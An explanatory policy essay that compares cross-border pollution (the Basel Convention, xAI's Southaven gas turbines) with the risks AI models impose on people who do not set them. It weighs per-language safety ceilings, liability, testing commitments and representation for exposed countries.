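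The memo's argument also needs the unstated premise that the people exposed share in the gains. Suppose residents of a rich country would need 100 million dollars to put up with a plant, and residents of a poor one would need 5 million. Moving the plant creates a gain of 95 million. If the owners pay the new neighbours 10 million, both sides are better off. If the owners pay a minister instead, the total gain is the same, but the neighbours are 5 million worse off.

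The memo ends by arguing that objections based on rights, morality or poor markets would count against almost every free-trade policy. But an official who admits toxic waste is selling other people's exposure, unlike a farmer who exports his own coffee. The memo's argument is stronger when dirty work pays wages. Men who break up old ships on the beaches of Bangladesh do dangerous work, but many would be poorer if rich countries kept the ships at home.

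### The Basel Convention

In 1988 Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste in the small port of Koko. An Italian businessman had stored them in a yard he rented from a local man for about 100 dollars a month. The landowner apparently did not know what was in the drums, and his neighbours had not agreed to have them there.

Scandals of this kind led governments to adopt the Basel Convention in 1989. Its central rule is prior informed consent, which for a shipment of hazardous waste works as follows:

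1. The exporting country, or the exporter through it, tells the importing country and any transit countries in writing what the waste is and where it will go.
2. The importing country agrees, refuses, sets conditions or asks for more information. It must also confirm that the exporter has a contract with a disposer who will handle the waste safely.
3. Only then may the exporting country let the shipment leave, with a document that each handler signs.
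4. The disposer reports when the waste arrives and when disposal is complete. If the disposer cannot carry out the contract and nobody finds a safe alternative, the exporting country must see that the waste comes back.

Under the Basel Convention, an exporting country must stop a shipment of hazardous waste if it has reason to think the importer will not manage the waste safely, even if the importer has agreed to take it. About 190 countries have joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and members may trade hazardous waste with the United States only under separate agreements.

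Governments give this consent, so a ministry in the capital can accept waste for a village that never hears of it, and a poor government may agree because it needs the money. Many developing countries therefore wanted a complete ban. In 1995 members adopted an amendment forbidding exports of hazardous waste from the richer countries to all others. It did not come into force until December 2019 and binds only members that ratify it, although the European Union had applied the ban since the late 1990s.

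Neither the Basel Convention nor its later export ban has clearly reduced the waste trade. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson compared waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after the countries joined, and in 2014 they reported almost no evidence that either measure had reduced trade. However, customs categories do not separate hazardous waste neatly from scrap, so their figures could miss a fall in the most dangerous shipments. The convention may also have made some shipments safer without reducing their number.

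Evasion of the rules on waste exports is easier to document. In 2006 a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura left Amsterdam after the price quoted for treating its oily waste rose sharply. A local contractor dumped the waste around Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, and tens of thousands of people sought medical care. Trafigura denied wrongdoing but paid the Ivorian government about $200 million. Exporters also evade the rules by labelling broken electronics as second-hand goods. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that 3.3 million tonnes of used and discarded electronics went from rich to poorer countries in 2022 without proper controls. Since January 2025 the Basel Convention has required the importing country's consent for shipments of all electronic waste, hazardous or not.

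The ban can also be too strict. It prohibits a European firm from sending hazardous scrap to a well-run recycler in a poorer country, even though a badly run recycler there is still allowed to take waste from neighbouring countries.

### The turbines at xAI's data centres

In the United States, a polluter does not need consent from people across a state line. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024. It installed as many as 35 gas turbines without permits in the Boxtown neighbourhood, according to the Memphis Flyer. Oil & Gas Watch reports that formerly enslaved people founded Boxtown after the Civil War, and that the area already had an oil refinery when xAI arrived.

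Estimates of the turbines' effect on Boxtown's air varied. A University of Memphis professor found no threat to local air if xAI's figures were right (*Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*, The Daily Memphian). Researchers who analysed satellite data for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis had risen by 3 per cent, but peak levels right around the site had risen by 79 per cent. In 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines, on condition that they used selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

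xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed less than 12 months. A year later there were 69 turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Taylor Logsdon, a neighbour who had bought her $79,000 house about 11 years earlier, told Gaffney that the noise kept her children awake and that she did not think the family could afford to move.

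*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to map pollution from the turbines. Nitrogen dioxide above the site rose by about half between April and July 2026, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the country. Of the roughly 116,000 people who live in the pollution hotspot, two-thirds live in Tennessee, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent are below the poverty line. In the surrounding Tennessee county, 52 per cent of people are Black and 18 per cent are below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is about 25 kilometres away.

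Estimates of the pollution differ. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from the list of turbines and their typical emissions. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated 870 kilograms an hour from satellite images in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, about 19 times what the permanent plant's permit would allow. They raised their readings by 78 per cent because the method gave low results at seven power stations with known emissions. For their figure to be right, the turbines without SCR would have to emit about two and a half times as much per unit of electricity as similar machines did in tests elsewhere, even if all of them ran at full power. That favours the lower figure, but xAI does not publish hourly emissions, which could settle the matter.

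At the lower emissions figure, Qiang and colleagues' main model gives about 4.4 early deaths a year from particles that form as the gases drift. If emissions were four times as high, there would be about 18 deaths a year. Only 18 per cent of the deaths would be in Mississippi. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma, ozone and the particles the turbines emit directly.

Fitting SCR to every turbine would prevent nearly nine in ten of these deaths. Whether it seems worth the money depends on whose deaths count and for how long:

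| Period counted | Deaths counted | Benefit per dollar spent on SCR for a new turbine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All states | $0.18 |
| 2 years | All states | $0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | All states | $1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years | Mississippi only | $0.27–0.29 |

A state that weighed only harm to its own residents would reject selective catalytic reduction (SCR), as the incentive model predicts for a decision-maker who bears little of the harm. A state would also reject SCR if it treated each turbine as temporary, although the turbine may run for decades elsewhere.

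xAI has a reasonable case on one point. Electricity from the local grid comes partly from coal, and once soot and sulphur count too, the turbines did about as much harm per unit of power as the grid in Qiang and colleagues' main model. But the company could have done much better, since 14 of its mobile turbines already had SCR.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, asking for pollution controls and fines. xAI replied that it had relied on the state's exemption and that such lawsuits by private groups were unconstitutional. The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting down the power supply would threaten national security. On 30 October a federal judge let the case go ahead. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its view but ruled that the turbines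 were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits. The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

Mississippi also approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, all with SCR, in March. State officials left the temporary turbines out of that review because those turbines needed no construction permit. A study cited by the NAACP estimated that fine particles from the permanent plant would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. In November the state's permit board heard a challenge to its own decision and upheld the decision, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

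xAI agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027. Now that the site has a grid connection, the company expects to be down to 12 turbines by the end of 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*. However, the state's permission for all the temporary units with SCR expires at the end of December. Unless officials change the order, any temporary turbines running in January will be the dirtier kind. Musk has meanwhile announced two more data centres at Southaven, as Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

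### From turbines to models

Decisions about AI models can go wrong in the same ways. Mississippi reviewed the turbines one at a time, and the total grew without anyone approving it. A developer may likewise judge each release by its marginal risk, which could let the total risk grow unapproved. A regulator concerned only with the EU market could overlook most of the people exposed, as Mississippi did.

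The people exposed to harm are much harder to identify with software than with pollution. Satellites could trace the Southaven plume because it started in one place and followed the wind. A model's bad advice can reach Kano and Memphis at the same time, and no census records who acted on it. A developer could use its logs to compare failures by language or country, but the logs would not include third parties, such as the patients of a hacked hospital. Researchers who study only what they can map would miss these third parties, much as the tract studies missed the neighbours across the street.

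Moving a power station to Southaven spares some other town, but English speakers are no safer when a chatbot fails in Hausa. The developer can therefore correct the failure without passing the danger to anyone else. Chatbot users also usually benefit from the product that puts them at risk, so a government that treated a flawed medical chatbot like toxic waste could leave its citizens worse off.

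Prior informed consent would also be difficult to apply to AI. An official can refuse drums of waste at a port, but a model arrives over the internet. A government can block a website or an app, though determined users often get round the block. It can do much less once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the copies cannot all be taken back in the way that Italy eventually took back the drums from Koko.

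## Ways to protect people who do not set the risk

Governments can rarely refuse an AI model the way they can refuse a shipment of waste, but they and others can change who decides about its risks, who pays for the harm, who benefits and what developers measure. Older industries have tried most of these changes, with mixed results.

### Limits set by regulators

According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation after weighing the risks against the benefits. Companies must then show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking that they do. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) see little reason left to treat AI as an exception.

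Governments have recently preferred to seek promises from AI developers. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that several developers agreed in December to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations. A company that passes an audit has still chosen how much risk remains, unless the auditors also set the standard.

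Experts broadly oppose letting AI companies alone set risk thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to score 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all. Leaving the decision to governments alone averaged −0.42, and panels of stakeholders were the most popular option. Two-thirds of the experts lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts want in countries exposed to risks they do not set.

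Aviation provides some of the best evidence for public limits. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about forty times lower in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977. Better engines, radar and training explain much of the fall, but regulators required many of those improvements.

Aviation also shows how regulators fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix, there might be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The following March, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed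 two days later.

Developers who warn that an AI regulator would come to depend on the companies it oversees can cite this case. But the case also shows why it helps to have several regulators, since foreign authorities acted when the FAA would not, although few foreign regulators could assess a new AI model on their own.

A numerical limit also requires something inspectors can measure. The experts in the survey generally agreed that nobody has a reliable method for estimating AI risks, and that companies might understate those risks to stay under a limit. Testers can count the dangerous answers a medical chatbot gives, so the share of such answers is much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe.

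### Liability, insurance and compensation funds

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if it was not careless. In the earlier model, if strict liability raised a developer's share of the harm from 20 to 40 per cent, the developer would spend about 21 million dollars on safety instead of 14 million, and the expected harm would halve. Victims would still have to prove that the AI model caused their injury, which is hard when someone who was already ill follows its bad advice.

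American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and all of them must contribute if one has an accident too large for its own policy to cover. This gives them a reason to watch each other. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their total liability, now at about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that the arrangement gets money to victims quickly, but that the cap does not limit the damage.

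Unlimited liability can fail to protect people too. Japanese law put no cap on what the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant would owe after an accident. The company's staff calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but the company had built no defences against one that size when the tsunami struck in 2011. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident. The government later had to rescue the company so that it could pay its victims.

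The international conventions on oil tanker spills are a better model for protecting people harmed from abroad. They make a tanker's owner strictly liable for spills, up to a cap, and require most owners to carry insurance. Victims sue in the country where the damage happened, and courts in other member countries must enforce the judgment. A fund financed by oil importers covers some of what the owner does not pay. A similar treaty for AI could let a Nigerian win a case in Lagos and collect the money in California. However, the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, never joined the tanker conventions. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, probably more because of double hulls and better navigation than because of liability.

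Developers object that heavy liability drives useful products off the market. This happened with vaccines in the United States in the early 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led most manufacturers to stop making it. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. In 2021 the World Health Organization and its partners set up a similar fund for Covid vaccines in 92 poorer countries, financed by a levy of ten cents a dose. This second fund scaled payments to the average income in the claimant's country, so it had the same bias as income-adjusted values of life.

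If developers paid a levy of ten cents a year for each of a billion chatbot users, it would raise 100 million dollars a year. But if every developer paid the same rate, none would save money by being safer. The rate would have to rise with each company's record of harm, which would require tracing injuries to particular models.

### Sharing the benefits

People who bear a risk can sometimes demand a share of what others gain from it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. In 2011 the organization's members agreed that manufacturers using its flu laboratory network would together pay 28 million dollars a year and promise part of their output in a pandemic. It is uncertain whether the manufacturers would keep that promise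 if their own governments wanted every dose.

Speakers of small languages have some bargaining power because developers need their texts and recordings to train AI models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to give its speech archive to outside companies and built its own speech recognition software instead. People who have nothing developers need lack this power, such as patients in a hospital that a hacker attacks using an AI model developed in another country.

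Much of the money now on offer is investment. According to Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026), the company plans to spend 50 billion dollars in developing countries by the end of the decade, including on multilingual AI. The UN secretary-general has called for a global AI fund of 3 billion dollars, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). A fund could pay for work in languages whose speakers are too few or too poor to attract a company. But neither sum makes an existing model safer. For example, if a developer's chatbot gave bad advice in Hausa, paying for a clinic in Kano would not correct that advice.

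### A ceiling for every language

A regulator could address that problem by applying the 2 per cent ceiling on dangerous medical answers to each language instead of to the average. If 12 per cent of the chatbot's medical answers in a language were dangerous, the developer would have to cut that rate to a sixth. Until then, it would have to withhold the chatbot from speakers of that language or limit it to safer subjects.

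Suppose that a million speakers of this language would each ask the chatbot ten questions a year, and that one dangerous answer in 10,000 causes a death. Suppose also that one sound answer in 50,000 prevents a death where doctors are scarce, but only one in 200,000 does where doctors are nearby, because people there have other sources of help. Finally, suppose that three million of the ten million questions concern doses and emergencies, and that these produce nine in ten of the dangerous answers. A narrower chatbot would decline those questions. The table shows the results for one year.

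| Version | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented, few doctors | Net lives saved, few doctors | Deaths prevented, doctors nearby | Net lives saved, doctors nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot, 12% dangerous | 120 | 176 | 56 | 44 | −76 |
| Narrower chatbot, 1.7% dangerous | 12 | 138 | 126 | 34 | 22 |
| Full chatbot, 2% dangerous | 20 | 196 | 176 | 49 | 29 |

If the only alternative to the flawed chatbot is none at all, each year of waiting costs 56 lives where doctors are scarce and saves 76 where they are nearby. More generally, let *f* be the share of dangerous answers and *r* the number of sound answers needed to make up for the harm of one dangerous answer. Releasing the chatbot then saves lives on balance if

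*r* < (1 − *f*)/*f*.

The right-hand side is about 7.3 at a 12 per cent failure rate and 49 at 2 per cent. In the example, *r* is 5 where doctors are scarce, so people there should want the chatbot now. It is 20 where doctors are nearby, so people there should want to wait for the improvement. Anyone whose *r* is above 49 would be better off without the chatbot even at a 2 per cent failure rate. A single ceiling therefore can't suit everyone who speaks the same language, let alone speakers of every language.

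The narrower chatbot does better than the flawed full version in both places and can go on sale immediately. But this comparison depends on sound answers being equally valuable on every subject. Where doctors are scarce, if sound answers about doses and emergencies saved lives three times as often as other answers, declining those questions would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

A ceiling might also change how fast the developer works. Suppose the developer would fix the full chatbot in a year under the ceiling, but would take 18 months if it could sell the flawed version in the meantime. Where doctors are scarce, 56 more people would die in the first year than if they had the flawed version. Over the next six months, the full version would save 60 more people than the flawed one, for a net gain of four lives. If the developer instead abandoned the language, 56 more people would die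 each year than with the flawed version. The ceiling is therefore riskiest for speakers of languages with few paying customers.

These death rates are invented, and Penda's trials in Nairobi were far too small to measure real ones. A regulator could start by allowing the narrower version and letting people opt in to the full one after a clear warning in their own language. This works when the harm falls on the user. But an attacker who wants help with weapons or hacking can write in whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so weak safeguards in one language endanger everyone. Ordinary speakers lose little from a strict limit on that kind of help, as long as the safeguards don't also block harmless questions.

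Checking each language takes money and time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent of answers are dangerous, a tester needs 149 independent prompts without a single dangerous answer. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 per cent, which is within the limit, would pass that test only about 22 per cent of the time, so a fair test must use more prompts and allow a few dangerous answers. At 1,000 prompts in each of 200 languages, and 20 dollars for a native speaker to prepare each prompt and check the answer, one round would cost 4 million dollars. The largest developers could easily afford this, but a start-up might respond by selling only in English. Finding qualified reviewers for 200 languages could also delay a release by more than one would expect from the cost.

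### Publishing results by language

A developer that had to publish its results by language could still sell a flawed product, but customers, journalists and health ministries could see the flaw. There is good evidence that this can work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying up to about 35 per cent of them. A follow-up study found that all three companies had since cut that error rate by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, still misclassified 31 per cent and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. Five companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that publicity made a difference.

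Developers can reasonably object that a table showing where a model gives the most help with weapons would be useful to terrorists. They could give those results to a regulator in confidence and publish the rest, such as results on medical advice and suicide.

Publication also requires good tests, and most languages have hardly any. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 public collections of tests covering 219 languages. The ten best-served languages typically had tests for 14 kinds of task, while 160 low-resource languages had tests for one to three, mainly translation and text classification. They call safety testing for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent". More than a third of the languages appear in only one dataset. If that dataset leaks into a model's training text, the model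 can score well because it has seen the answers, and outsiders have no other test to check the score against.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, leading AI developers promised to improve this kind of testing when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and four Indian developers. One commitment is to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to make AI effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", according to the Indian government's release.

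Signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments agreed to work with governments and local groups on datasets, tests and expertise for under-represented languages. The official wording, quoted in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), leaves them "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". It does not set a maximum failure rate, specify which languages to cover or require companies to publish safety results. A company could therefore fully meet the commitment by helping to build a Hausa test, even if 12 per cent of its medical chatbot's answers in Hausa were dangerous.

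The commitments are voluntary. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that the minister who announced them gave no timetable or means of enforcement. The Asia Group reports that companies should publish the usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and are expected to describe their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7 countries.

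Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as a major step but want independent testers and regular publication of detailed results. They also want companies to tell the communities they consult what changed because of the consultation. Their example of a bad test is a set of health questions translated from English, which might leave out tuberculosis, a common disease in India. A better test is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, built with Indian community health workers. The workers could tell the developers which words patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

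Companies have done some relevant work. Anthropic was improving its models in ten Indian languages around the time of the summit, according to The Decoder, and it announced tests designed with Indian organisations in fields such as farming and law. The developers' association has published advice on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages. Microsoft, one of the signatories, has helped to document the problem through Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit, which came from its research laboratory in India. Bhatia and colleagues were already citing a Microsoft survey of this kind in April, so the audit is better evidence of where the signatories started than of what they have done since.

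Outsiders have also contributed *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a free set of safety and fairness tests for India built on software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A small model on the tester's own computer grades the answers, which makes the tests affordable, but AI graders have been unreliable in Indian languages such as Telugu.

Results are harder to find than tools and partnerships. Anthropic's autumn model summaries, for example, included no results broken down by language. The commitment may lead to better tests, but it does not require companies to act on a bad score.

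### Citizen panels

Several organisations have asked the public to help write rules for AI, and some of the answers changed those rules:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.
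- In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its written rules for how models should behave. It adopted some of the changes that their answers suggested and rejected or postponed others.
- In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities. A few months later Taiwan passed a law with measures the group had supported, such as making platforms verify advertisers. The ministry already wanted to act, so the panel may have strengthened the law more than caused it.

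All three dealt with how a model or platform should behave, not with how much residual risk people should have to live with. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came closer in 2024 with a public consultation on AI risk thresholds. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took part in Schuett and colleagues' expert survey. The questions were open-ended and technical, for instance about limits based on computing power. The organisers advertised the consultation on the OECD's AI website, by email and on LinkedIn, so a market trader in Kano was unlikely to see it.

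Developers doubt that the public can judge technical risks, and many experts seem to agree. The specialists in the survey gave the general public the least support of six groups that might advise on risk thresholds, and academics the most. They also gave people's preferences the least support of nine possible justifications for a threshold.

The objection is sound for questions such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but much weaker for questions of value. Experts can estimate that the flawed chatbot would prevent 176 deaths and cause 120 where doctors are scarce, but they cannot settle by expertise whether those deaths count equally. If people there thought a death caused by the chatbot was twice as bad as a death from lack of care, the chatbot's net effect would change from 56 lives saved to the equivalent of 64 lost, and they would prefer to wait, though they would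 still want the narrower version.

In England, NICE, the agency that decides which treatments are worth public money, for years consulted a Citizens Council of about 30 members of the public on similar questions. In 2006 a majority of the council wanted NICE to allow extra spending to rescue identifiable people in immediate danger, such as Frick's trapped miner. NICE declined because other patients would have lost treatment. The council had some influence, but NICE did not have to follow its advice and chose the questions it considered. An AI developer that ran its own panel could also ignore the panel's advice and choose its questions, and might avoid asking whether to release a model at all.

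### Who could speak for people abroad

National governments are the obvious representatives of people exposed to the risk, but their influence over AI companies depends heavily on the size of their markets. The Decoder reports that India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, second only to the United States, so OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to listen to its government. Nigeria has less to bargain with, and a country of two million people has almost nothing. Some governments are also a danger to the people they claim to represent. Myanmar's army, for example, persecuted the Rohingya and could hardly have represented them.

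Smaller countries could negotiate together through bodies such as the African Union. At the New Delhi summit, ministers and AI safety experts discussed how developing countries could act together to shape safety standards, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026). A regional regulator could afford specialists that one poor country could not, but it might also set one rule for places with very different needs.

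A foreign regulator can sometimes judge a risk from the point of view of the people who would bear it. The European Medicines Agency has a procedure for assessing medicines intended for use outside the European Union, in which experts from the World Health Organization and the countries concerned can take part. In 2020 the agency supported a vaginal ring that releases the drug dapivirine and cuts women's risk of HIV by about 30 per cent. The developer withdrew its application in the United States the following year after learning that the FDA was unlikely to approve the ring because American women had more effective options. Several African countries approved it for women who could not or would not take a daily pill. An AI regulator could likewise assess a medical chatbot for use in a district without doctors, rather than by the standard it would have to meet in London.

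International institutes could do the technical work, but a country can take part in a test without controlling it. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore and Britain led the network's 2025 exercise on AI agents, for which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The same study examined 12 African testing projects and found that those who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding and model access it relied on were at most partly independent. It also cites a UN estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

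IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that an Indian minister told a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 that developing countries must close such gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. Waiting for that would leave the current decision-makers in charge for years. Governments could give exposed countries a vote now and build up those countries' technical capacity at the same time.

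The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, shows how people affected by decisions can have a vote on them. Its board has ten votes for donors and ten for a group that includes developing countries, charities and people living with the diseases. A decision normally needs two-thirds of each group, so neither group can impose a decision on the other, and one person's objection cannot block it. Choosing who represents millions of patients is difficult, and delegates whose organisations depend on the fund's money may hesitate to oppose it.

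A network of AI institutes could use the same rule to decide what to test and what failure rate to recommend. Kenya and other exposed countries could then block a testing exercise that ignored their languages. They would still need their own computing power and access to the models to check the results without help from Singapore or Britain.
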